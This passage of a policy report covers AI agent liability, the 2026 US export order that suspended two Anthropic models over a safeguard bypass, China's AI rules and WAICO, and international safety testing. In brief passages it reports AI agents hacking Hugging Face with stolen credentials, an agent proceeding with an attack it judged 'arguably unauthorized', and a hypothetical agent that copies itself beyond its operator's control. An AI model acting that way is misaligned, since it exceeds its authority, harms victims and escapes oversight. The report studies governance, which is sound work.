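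Liability is also worth little if the defendant cannot pay, which is why most countries require drivers to have insurance. In 2020 the European Parliament recommended strict liability and compulsory insurance for operators of high-risk AI, with compensation of up to €2 million for death or injury, but the Commission did not adopt the plan. Insurers can price car insurance because accidents are common and mostly unrelated. They have few records of AI agents causing damage, and one flaw in a popular model could affect thousands of customers on the same day. If 1,000 agents each caused a loss like the one in Lyon, repairs would cost €300 million. Governments could cap the insurance and cover the largest losses themselves, though taxpayers would then carry part of the risk that developers create.

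A victim must also find out whose agent it was. The Agent Name Service, which the Linux Foundation launched as a project on 10 November, is meant to identify agents roughly as domain names and security certificates identify websites, as Lopez explains. Senator Mark Warner has proposed a federal registry of trusted agents and wants agents to have a fiduciary duty to act in their users' interests, as financial advisers do, according to CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says*.

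Identification works well only for agents that behave properly. The agents that attacked Hugging Face used other people's credentials, and an agent that does that could also operate without its own. Websites could refuse all unidentified agents, but would then have to tell them apart from people, who often have good reasons to stay anonymous. Lopez also raises the possibility of an agent that copies itself to a rented server and pays for it with its own cryptocurrency. Nobody has documented such an agent. If one appeared, a registry might show who launched it, but it would no longer have an operator who could switch it off.

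Some people would place legal duties on AI systems themselves. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested considering a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, and more than 150 experts signed an open letter against it. An agent with no property cannot pay damages, and a fine or prison sentence would not deter it. Worse, companies could blame the agent for harm they should have prevented.

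In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a narrower version, under which agents would have legal duties without the rights of a person, and developers would have to design them to refuse illegal actions. OpenAI already asks models to respect applicable laws in its Model Spec, but the agent that recognised its attack as "arguably unauthorized" went ahead, so a written duty is not enough without reliable training. Legislators would also have to decide which laws an agent must follow. In the Lyon example, the developer, the user and the victim are spread across France, California and Illinois. All three forbid hacking, but their laws differ on much else that an agent might do, such as collecting personal data or publishing an insult.

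## The American order that shut down two models worldwide

Lawsuits over AI agents compensate people only after harm has occurred. In June 2026 the US government tried to act before harm occurred, and its order led Anthropic to switch off two of the world's most capable models for every customer. The order was an export control, which requires a company to get a licence before sending certain goods, software or technology to foreigners. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, identifies it as the first export control enforced against access to an AI model.

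### From release to return

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. Anthropic offered it only to partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software. About 200 firms already had access to Mythos through the programme, according to *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026). Fable 5 was for the general public, and it passed certain requests about cybersecurity and biology to an older model, Opus 4.8.

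Within days, officials learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. The officials tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, one of them said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model. It had 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). The letter also threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*, which cites a Bloomberg report. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone that night and left its other models running.

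After two weeks of talks, Lutnick allowed a list of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again, and four days later he withdrew the order. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the list had more than 100 organisations.

| Date | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The public | Project Glasswing partners |
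| Night of 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | Approved American organisations, including their foreign employees |
| 1 July | The public | Approved American organisations; talks continued about other partners, including foreign ones |

In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

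### When access counts as an export

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) privately tell a single company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. BIS has regularly used such letters to keep chips and chipmaking equipment from specific buyers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says the tool is not new but calls the breadth of this order unprecedented.

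The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, through a rule on "deemed exports". If a chip company in Texas shows a controlled design to an engineer who is an Indian citizen on a work visa, the law treats this as an export to India, although the design never leaves Texas. Lawful permanent residents do not count as foreign persons.

The rule fits a chip design better than a chatbot, because the Texan engineer sees the design itself, while someone using Fable sees only its answers. Fable's weights and source code stay on the company's servers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that BIS explained in 2016 that merely potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it. BIS also said in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely is not an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export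 Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In January the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. The bill suggests that many legislators thought BIS lacked this power.

Commerce could argue that distillation makes access equivalent to a release, because a foreign laboratory can copy some of a model's abilities without seeing its weights. But the deemed-export rule exempts compiled software, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Commerce could also argue that some answers are themselves controlled technology, for example if they contain information needed to operate a cyberweapon. Rozenshtein finds this plausible, but it justifies blocking all foreign use only if the company's filters cannot stop those answers. The two sides disagreed about whether the filters could.

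The legal grounds stated in the letter were also narrower than the order. One was a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, but the order applied equally to Canadians and Danes. The other was a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies. On 18 June, four members of Congress, two from each party, asked whether Commerce had followed the consultation process that goes with this power. Their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) contained twelve questions, which also covered the evidence, the tests and the criteria for lifting the order.

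No court has answered the legal question. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order cancelled, according to The Next Web (2026). It dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). A government that lifts an order within weeks can avoid a ruling on it and then use the same power again.

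### How a nationality rule became a global shutdown

X could use internet addresses to restrict Grok by country, but those addresses do not show citizenship. Anthropic would have needed a licence to serve a French engineer in Chicago on a work visa, but not a French colleague in the same office who was a permanent resident, even though their requests came from the same address. Axios reported that the controls applied to any location outside the United States as well as to foreigners within it, so they would also have covered an American colleague on a trip to Paris.

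Many people also use a model without having an account with its developer. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that companies build models into sales platforms, coding tools and automated agents, so a foreign employee may be using Fable 5 without knowing it. Anthropic would have needed each of these companies to check its staff and users. Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time and faced criminal penalties for a mistake, so it could only comply quickly by disabling the models for everyone.

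The order covered Anthropic's foreign employees too. Rozenshtein warned that this might keep away some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. The letter of 26 June lifted the restriction on foreign employees' use of Mythos 5.

During the shutdown, Anthropic changed its privacy policy so it could collect data on citizenship and nationality, and HSF Kramer presumes it did this to comply with the order. If the company can sort its users by nationality next time, Americans may keep their access while everyone else loses it. That would be less disruptive, but American customers would also have less reason to demand a reversal.

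### How dangerous was the bypass?

David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, gave the government's side. According to Rozenshtein, Sacks said a trusted partner of both the company and the government had shown that the bypass could enable the "operability of a cyber weapon". By Sacks's account, Anthropic refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and the order was a last resort. An official told Axios that the government also needed a few weeks to strengthen its own defences, a reason that would apply to any model with the same abilities, however good its safeguards.

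Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had seen only a narrow bypass, which revealed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. It said that recalling models on such grounds across the industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It later tested eight other models, some its own and some competitors', including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that all of them could produce the one attack demonstration in Amazon's report.

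Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but IAPP's *The Anthropic episode* cites a press report that some of the officials involved later considered the document behind the alarm misleading, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the same capabilities. Still, the comparison shows only that this bypass released nothing unusual. Fable 5 also has the stronger abilities of Mythos 5, behind safeguards, and Anthropic thinks somebody will probably find a way to unlock a wide range of them eventually. Commerce would have had a much better case with evidence that this had happened or was close, but Anthropic says the letter gave no specific details of the concern.

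To settle the dispute, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks dangerous requests and answers. It stops the technique described in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic reports that CAISI, the government's testing centre, examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the government's own testers thought highly of the safeguards in place when Lutnick issued his order.

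### A recall without a standard

Developers and governments had no agreed measure of how serious a bypass is, and no threshold at which a model should come off the market. Anthropic has since proposed one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a bypass on four criteria:

1. How far it takes a user beyond what existing tools can already do.
2. How many different kinds of attack it works for.
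3. How little effort it takes to turn it into a real attack.
4. How easily other people can find it.

On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's finding would score low on the first criterion, but that score depends on which other tools exist. A bypass that looks alarming in June may look ordinary by December because competitors have released equally capable models, even though attackers can do more harm with it than before. Each developer could then defend a weak safeguard by pointing to the others. The proposal also covers how urgently companies should respond, not when a government should order a recall, so it would leave much of June's dispute unresolved.

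An order that takes effect within hours is valuable if a model is already helping attackers, since the usual rulemaking process can take many months. Commerce saved time by skipping most of the checks on its decision. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that no other department had reviewed the order and that the law did not require a review. He denied that a phone call had prompted the order and said officials had assessed the risks themselves, according to S&P Global (2026). Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) points out that the letter that ended the episode contains no criteria for reimposing the controls and no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. The law firm represented Legion, but its reading of the letter is hard to dispute.

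These gaps matter more because the government was already feuding with Anthropic. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to allow unrestricted military use of its models. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. None of this proves that officials were retaliating, but a published standard would have made that suspicion much easier to dismiss.

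Few critics wanted the government to have no power. Senator Mark Warner told CyberScoop that export restrictions on frontier models might sometimes be justified if there was "a transparent, risk-based process". Anthropic also wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, under a statute with fair and clear procedures.

### The request to OpenAI

On 26 June, the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI released its new model, GPT-5.6, only to selected partners whom the government had approved. It did so at the administration's request, without an export order. OpenAI called this a short-term step towards a wider release in the following weeks. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that it "isn't quite the process that we think is optimal", as Sobhan reports.

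The executive order behind the voluntary review had explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing. But at the July hearing, S&P Global reported, Kessler warned that BIS had "tools at our disposal" to restrict the models of any company that ignored the review. After what had happened to Anthropic, developers would have found it hard to treat a government request as optional.

### Dependence on one government's decision

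Shortly before the order, the EU had negotiated access to Mythos 5 for its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. The shutdown also cut off companies and agencies in allied countries that wanted to use the models to find flaws in their own systems before attackers did. More than 100 American and allied security experts signed an open letter asking Washington to lift the restrictions.

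Thomas Regnier, the European Commission spokesman, said emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5 & Mythos 5* describes the suspension as the long-feared "kill switch" come true, and notes that in 2019 Adobe suspended its services in Venezuela after an American executive order. Sandra Wachter of the University of Oxford said in Fortune's *Anthropic shutdown sparks global scramble for sovereign AI* (2026) that Europeans had always known of their dependence on American technology "but never really felt" it.

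The order did not target Europe, and Americans lost the models too, so "kill switch" overstates what happened in one respect. IAPP's article describes the episode as a security problem that needs better governance. But the intention matters little to a hospital or bank whose software stops working, and foreign governments had no part in the decision. The European Commission can also recall models, but only from the EU market, while the US government can shut down an American company's model everywhere, as long as the company runs it on its own servers.

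Governments could reduce this dependence by building their own models. The Commission published a package on technological sovereignty on 3 June, before the shutdown, and Fortune reported a proposal for the EU to pool computing power with Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain. Neither will produce a rival to Mythos soon, because European developers are behind and lack large data centres and enough electricity. Open-weight models are available immediately, and no government can switch off or recall a downloaded copy, even if the model turns out to be dangerous.

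Chinese models reportedly do most of what Fable 5 does, so American restrictions may also send customers to China. The United States in turn depends on its allies, because the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and others control essential parts of chip production. The German Marshall Fund article cites this mutual dependence to argue for a transatlantic working group that would settle such disputes before they disrupt access.

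### The rules since June

Congress has not passed a law that settles when Commerce may restrict a model. A new Bureau of Industry and Security rule on remote access took effect on 19 November, but it concerns chips. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre that provides large amounts of computing to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) describes this as an extension of the existing chip controls. The licence requirement does not depend on whether a person who sends a question to a chatbot has received an export.

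The same rule formally repealed the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS had never enforced. The repeal removed the export category for AI model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS could still create a temporary category with published technical limits, as Mayer Brown suggested in June. Unless it does, another private letter to a single company remains the quickest way for Commerce to stop a model.

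## China's rules and its World AI Cooperation Organisation

Like the US Commerce Department, China's regulators can restrict an AI service without waiting for a new statute. They mostly do so through published rules, each covering one kind of service or one problem, which they revise as the technology changes. China also wants a larger role in setting rules abroad. In July 2026 it founded the World AI Cooperation Organisation in Shanghai. By then, developers in many countries were already building on Chinese models.

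### Narrow rules, issued quickly

China's lead AI regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which also supervises online censorship. Its rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022. It adopted rules on "deep synthesis", which covers deepfakes and other artificial media, on 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. By 11 April 2023 it had drafted rules for chatbots and image generators. These Interim Measures on generative AI took effect on 15 August, 258 days after ChatGPT's release, while the EU's duties on general-purpose models took effect 976 days after it.

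CAC and its partner ministries could move quickly because such rules don't need a legislative vote, and they also revised the text quickly. The April draft required generated content to be "true and accurate", which no language model developer could guarantee. The final version called for effective measures to make output more accurate, and it exempted research and services not offered to the public in mainland China. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), contributor Kristy Loke describes an accompanying message in which the State Council, China's cabinet, told regulators to keep their prohibitions narrow and not to deter good-faith innovation.

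| Document | Date | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures on generative AI | In force 15 August 2023 | Duties on public services, with a security assessment and filing |
| Basic security requirements | Technical document, February 2024; national standard in force 1 November 2025 | Numerical tests for data and answers |
| AI Safety Governance Framework | September 2024; version 2.0, September 2025 | Voluntary guidance on a wide range of risks |
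| Labelling measures | In force 1 September 2025 | Visible and hidden labels on AI-generated content |
| Amended Cybersecurity Law | In force 1 January 2026 | A general article on AI, and higher fines |

### One chatbot's route to release

Suppose a start-up in Chengdu trains its own model and wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public. The 2023 measures require a security assessment and a filing for any service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, and regulators apply this broadly to public chatbots. Under the thresholds in the 2024 technical document, the company would go through these steps:

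1. It checks at least 4,000 items of training data by hand, and at least 96% must be acceptable. It must reject any source in which more than 5% of the content is illegal or harmful.
2. It writes at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 listed risks and puts at least 1,000 of them to the chatbot. At least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.
3. It tests refusals. The chatbot must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should not answer, and at most 5% of a separate set that it should.
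4. It sends the results, its test questions and its list of blocked keywords to CAC's provincial office. Officials review the file, try out the chatbot and pass the application to Beijing.
5. Once CAC accepts the filing, the company opens the service, verifies its users' identities and labels what the chatbot produces.
6. If the chatbot later generates illegal content, the company must stop it, correct the model and report the matter. After a major update, the company must repeat the assessment itself.

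A business that builds on a model CAC has already accepted usually only has to register with the provincial office. Other businesses may wait a long time, and the measures set no deadline for a decision. Baidu presented its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 and could not open it to everyone until 31 August. By March 2025, CAC had accepted 346 services.

The labelling rules still apply after the chatbot's output leaves the company. If a user generates a picture of a flooded street, the picture must carry a visible label, and the file must contain hidden data identifying it as artificial and naming the provider. When the user posts the picture, the social network must check for this data and warn viewers. If the data is missing but the network detects signs of AI, it must label the picture as suspected AI content. A screenshot can remove the hidden data, so the rules depend partly on imperfect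 detection tools.

The amended Cybersecurity Law ranks high in Chinese law, but its article on AI gives developers no new test to pass. The article commits the state to supporting research and computing infrastructure and to strengthening risk monitoring. The maximum fine for the worst breaches of the law rose to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million), but this is a small sum for a large developer, which has much more to fear from CAC keeping its product off the market.

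### What the rules mean by safety

The first group of risks on the 2024 list concerns "core socialist values" and includes calls to overthrow the government or damage national unity. The other groups cover discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. A European regulator would find much of the list familiar, apart from the political content.

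Alvin Wang Graylin reports from the 2026 conference in Shanghai that Chinese authorities still focus on information security and political content. They pay much less attention to catastrophic misuse or to systems that escape human control, and Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as compliance. The thresholds fit this priority, since a chatbot that gives 100 unacceptable answers to 1,000 questions still passes. That rate may be tolerable for rude or biased remarks, but even one answer with instructions for making a biological weapon could be too many.

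The documents do cover catastrophic risks, however. The 2024 requirements told developers to watch for models that deceive people, copy themselves, or help with malware or chemical or biological weapons, but set no standard that models had to meet. Version 2.0 of the Safety Governance Framework discusses loss of control at more length, but it is voluntary.

President Xi Jinping spoke of AI "loss of control" at the Shanghai conference in July 2026. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments on the speech, Rebecca Arcesati writes that this was Xi's first known mention of the risk in connection with AI specifically. She suggests that his distinction between "inherent and secondary risks" might show concern about flaws in the models themselves. But the Framework had already sorted risks in similar terms, so his speechwriters may only have been drawing on existing guidance.

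Paul Triolo is more optimistic than Graylin about the same conference and sees Chinese thinking on safety changing. He describes the Shanghai AI Laboratory as perhaps the country's most capable tester of frontier models. But the laboratory also builds models that compete with those it might test, and there is little public evidence that it can demand access before a release or that its findings affect approval. Xiaomeng Lu, another DigiChina contributor, calls the current requirements on foundation models modest. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China expects more testing before release and stricter limits on what companies may publish.

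### What the speed costs

China had binding duties on chatbots two years before the EU did, and its industry grew under them. Loke points out that DeepSeek-V3, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 all appeared after the 2023 measures. This is good evidence against the claim that any early regulation will stop AI development, but it leaves out the products that companies abandoned or that CAC never accepted.

The method also resembles Collingridge's advice to proceed in small steps. An interim rule on one service does limited damage if it is wrong, and officials can change a pass rate in a technical standard without reopening the law. Like the EU, China had a problem with late standards, as the detailed tests arrived six months after the duties. In the meantime CAC decided individual cases, so companies got their answers from officials rather than from a text that a competitor or a court could also read.

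That discretion makes the system hard to predict, because a developer cannot know when CAC will decide or whether a sensitive anniversary will change which answers are acceptable. Outsiders learn even less, since CAC publishes the names of accepted services but not their test results or its reasons for rejecting others. This makes it hard for others to learn from mistakes. California, by contrast, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and summaries of their risk assessments.

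The rules do the most harm to freedom of expression. The 5% limit on unnecessary refusals is supposed to stop developers from blocking too much, and chatbots are expected to answer some questions about China's political system and history. But a chatbot can meet the limit by repeating the official position. A company also risks much more from one forbidden answer about a political leader than from many dull ones, so it has good reason to block more than the rules require. Other governments could copy the short rules and fast revisions without the political content, but the speed would be harder to copy in most democracies, where regulators must consult the public properly, give reasons and defend decisions in court.

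### The organisation in Shanghai

Premier Li Qiang proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries, including China, signed the founding agreement in Shanghai, where the organisation has its headquarters. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental body that follows the purposes of the UN Charter and promotes cooperation and global governance.

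Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) then listed 16 members from Asia (including Russia), 13 from Africa, five from Latin America and the Caribbean, and three from Europe: Belarus, Serbia and Georgia. No major Western democracy has joined. The members have roughly 40% of the world's population, and China accounts for more than two-fifths of that. SESEC cites a higher Chinese estimate of nearly half.

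A Council makes the decisions, and a Secretariat carries them out. The Council can admit observers and set up working groups. Any state may join. 孙 and 周 (2026), in *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作*, a report for the state news agency Xinhua, list three priorities:

- training, joint research and wider access to AI for developing countries;
- matching countries that need technology with those that can supply it, and building open-source projects together;
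- supporting the United Nations, including its Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation.

They also assure countries that membership will not unnecessarily limit their AI development or their cooperation with others. Official descriptions mention no power to inspect laboratories, approve models or punish members. A legal proposal on Völkerrechtsblog, an international-law blog, had described a much stronger WAICO that would harmonise safety standards and monitor compliance. The organisation China founded creates no new legal duty for the start-up in Chengdu or its customers in Jakarta.

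China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November. China was the first of the 38 founding members to approve it, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). Russia's government accepted it later that month (Казаков, *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ*, 2026).

### Partner or rival

China argues that most countries have had little say over a technology they increasingly need. The Next Web's *China pitches free AI for the developing world* (2026) recounts that in June, days after Washington's order had cut off Anthropic's two strongest models, the G7 discussed giving "trusted partners" access to American models. At the same time, China was inviting every country to join its World AI Cooperation Organisation. A minister in Zambia could reasonably see China's offer as the more reliable one.

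Xi also promised 5,000 training places over five years, cooperation centres with six regional groups, and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries, according to bne IntelliNews' *Xi positions China to challenge US grip on global AI rules* (2026). Brazil's government said WAICO would help narrow gaps in access and let members coordinate their strategies.

Michael Caster of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 sees the World AI Cooperation Organisation as part of a strategy of parallel institutions under Beijing's leadership. In CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), he argues that China's idea of "cyber sovereignty" frees governments from human rights law online. The organisation could spread this idea without issuing binding rules, by training officials and drafting technical standards until Chinese practice became the norm. There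 is some precedent for this. *Token diplomacy* (Capelouto, 2026) reports that Chinese companies helped shape UN standards on facial recognition that many developing countries have adopted. The US State Department predicts dependence on Chinese infrastructure.

Other critics doubt the organisation will do much. Veronika Blablová of CEIAS, a research institute on Asia, calls it mostly a container for work China was already doing with individual countries. Schaefer notes that China's earlier attempts to found technology organisations have had little success.

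Graylin thinks China intends the organisation to be a rival, but that its actual programme is that of a partner and closely resembles a fund the UN has proposed. Graylin recommends that other governments seek observer status and join the technical work. This seems sensible, because observers would lose little and could see early whether training courses were turning into technical standards.

The United States has its own group and signed an AI Opportunity Statement with 35 countries in June. Kazakhstan is reportedly the only country in both groups. In practice, the divide between governments is less clear. Capelouto found that Tanzania, a WAICO member, is planning a national model that local start-ups could build with either Chinese or American technology. Cameroon, another member, is testing a small model for civil servants on an IBM mainframe.

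### A published model cannot be recalled

Chinese influence may spread further through open-weight models than through any organisation. At the Shanghai conference, the Beijing company Moonshot AI presented Kimi K3, which it called the world's largest open model. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) gives the model's size as 2.8 trillion parameters. Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, wrote for CEIAS that Kimi K3 approaches frontier quality at a fraction of Western prices.

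At four bits per parameter, a model of that size takes up about 1.4 terabytes and fits on an ordinary external hard drive. Once a company has published the weights, a regulator can order it to delete its own copy but cannot order the deletion of copies in other countries. The company cannot correct those copies or see how people use them. Someone who downloads the model can train it further until it no longer refuses dangerous requests.

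China's content rules have the same limit. They mainly regulate services for the public in mainland China, and the keyword filters are built into the service rather than the model's weights. Some Chinese models used abroad answer questions that a chatbot in China might block, and users can alter the remaining restrictions. Training can still leave a political slant in the model. Capelouto describes a test in which China's position on Taiwan influenced a DeepSeek-based research assistant's answers about semiconductors.

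A regulator can still require hosting companies to monitor use or block known abuses. Running a model with trillions of parameters takes expensive servers, so most people will use one through a host. But hosts in other countries may ignore such rules, and the rules will cover less use as models small enough for a good laptop, such as gpt-oss-20b, improve. The most reliable check therefore comes before publication, when the developer and any government testers can still change their minds.

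There are strong arguments against simply banning the publication of model weights. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, an American proprietary model refused to help with the defence and a Chinese open-weight model, GLM-5.2, helped instead, according to Loke. Downloaded models would also keep working after a shutdown order like the one in June.

The American dispute over Kimi K3 concerned intellectual property and access to chips as well as safety. The Trump administration accuses Chinese laboratories of stealing intellectual property through distillation, and in the week after the conference Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that "open source is not open season on American IP". Moonshot also allegedly used advanced Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, the kind of access that the Commerce Department restricted in November. Even if both accusations are correct, the remedies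 apply to future training. Washington could forbid American companies to host K3, but developers elsewhere could keep using it.

China was meanwhile considering its own limits. Reuters and the Financial Times reported in July that officials had discussed with large technology companies how to restrict foreign access to the most capable models, including some not yet released, and might tighten export controls on advanced models. China already has legal tools for this. In 2020 it added certain recommendation algorithms to its list of restricted exports while the United States was pressing for a sale of TikTok.

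Laboratory leaders told Graylin that they had felt no government pressure to close their models. Graylin suggests that the companies did not yet know about the planned limits, that officials disagreed, or that the limits were narrower than a general ban on open weights. Arcesati adds that the motive could be fear of dangerous models or a wish to keep Chinese know-how in the country. Controls would be hard to reconcile with Xi's speech at the conference, in which he praised open source and criticised countries that define national security too broadly.

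Chinese companies may stop releasing their models openly for commercial reasons before any regulator makes them. Frontier training is expensive, and García Herrero points out that a company can hardly charge a lasting premium for a model that anyone can download. Alibaba already keeps some of its models closed, which the laboratory leaders described as a business decision.

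## Summits, joint testing and shared technical standards

Governments can cooperate on AI without founding an organisation or signing a treaty. Since 2023 they have held summits, jointly tested models and worked on common technical standards. No authority can fine a company for ignoring the results unless they are written into law.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and three more summits followed.

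| Summit | Government text | Who signed | Company promises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Declaration on the risks of frontier AI | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | Cooperation with government safety tests |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Declaration on safe, innovative and inclusive AI | Ten countries and the EU | Safety frameworks and limits on risk |
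| Paris, February 2025 | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | 58 countries, including China and India but not the United States or Britain | Frameworks promised in Seoul fell due |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Declaration on AI's impact | About 90 countries and organisations, including the United States and China | Data on AI use, and tests in more languages |

The Seoul pledge was the most demanding. Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and China's Zhipu AI, promised to publish safety frameworks by the Paris summit. They also promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. xAI had only a draft by the deadline and finished it in August 2025. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote into its framework that it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable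 safeguards. Companies reasonably fear being undercut, but a clause like this lets the least careful company weaken the others' promises.

In *Global AI governance at a crossroads*, Abdel-Hameed Nawar, an economist at Cairo University, contrasts the last two summits. He writes that the United States and Britain declined to sign in Paris, arguing that the text lacked "operational clarity" and neglected national security. The United States then signed the New Delhi declaration, which was plainly voluntary. Nawar concludes that the United States accepts coordination as long as it is not binding. The number of signatories to the New Delhi declaration kept growing after the summit. Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026) gives 86 countries and two international organisations, while Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives a combined total of 91.

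The companies' promises also changed. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and several Indian developers among those that agreed to improve measurement of AI's economic use and testing of models across languages. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* notes that they kept "flexibility" over tools and methods. The new pledges are useful, especially for people who don't speak English, but they do not require any company to hold back a model.

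### The network of government institutes

In Seoul, governments also agreed to link their AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test models. The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, represented by CAISI. China and India are not members.

After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the network changed its mandate and name, according to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*. It is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). The American and British institutes had already dropped "safety" from their names.

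Britain is coordinating the network in 2026. The UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out what members agree on. For example, evaluators should state their purpose before they start, report uncertainty and explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the test. Members have not settled how much detail is safe to share, or how to test a whole AI system rather than the model inside it.

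The network completed its first best-practice guide in July 2026, twenty months after it was founded. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) covers tests in which software, often another AI model, grades the answers. It leaves out agents, attempts to break a model's safeguards, and the interpretation of results. Also in July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face. The members plan to work on agents next, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

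### Three joint tests

In the first exercise, in late 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B. They chose easy public benchmarks because they wanted to compare their own methods. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) gives these scores for school mathematics and for a reading test that includes unanswerable questions:

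| Institute | Mathematics, % correct | Reading score, % |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, later corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 | 73.3 |
| United States | 96.4 | 82.7 |

The institutes traced the gap in mathematics scores to how their software extracted the final answer from the model's text and to limits on how much the model could write. The reading scores differed because the American institute chose to have the model reason step by step and spent extra time improving its instructions, while the other two chose to give it basic instructions. If a law had set a pass mark of 80% in reading, the same model would have passed the American institute's test and failed the British and Singaporean ones.

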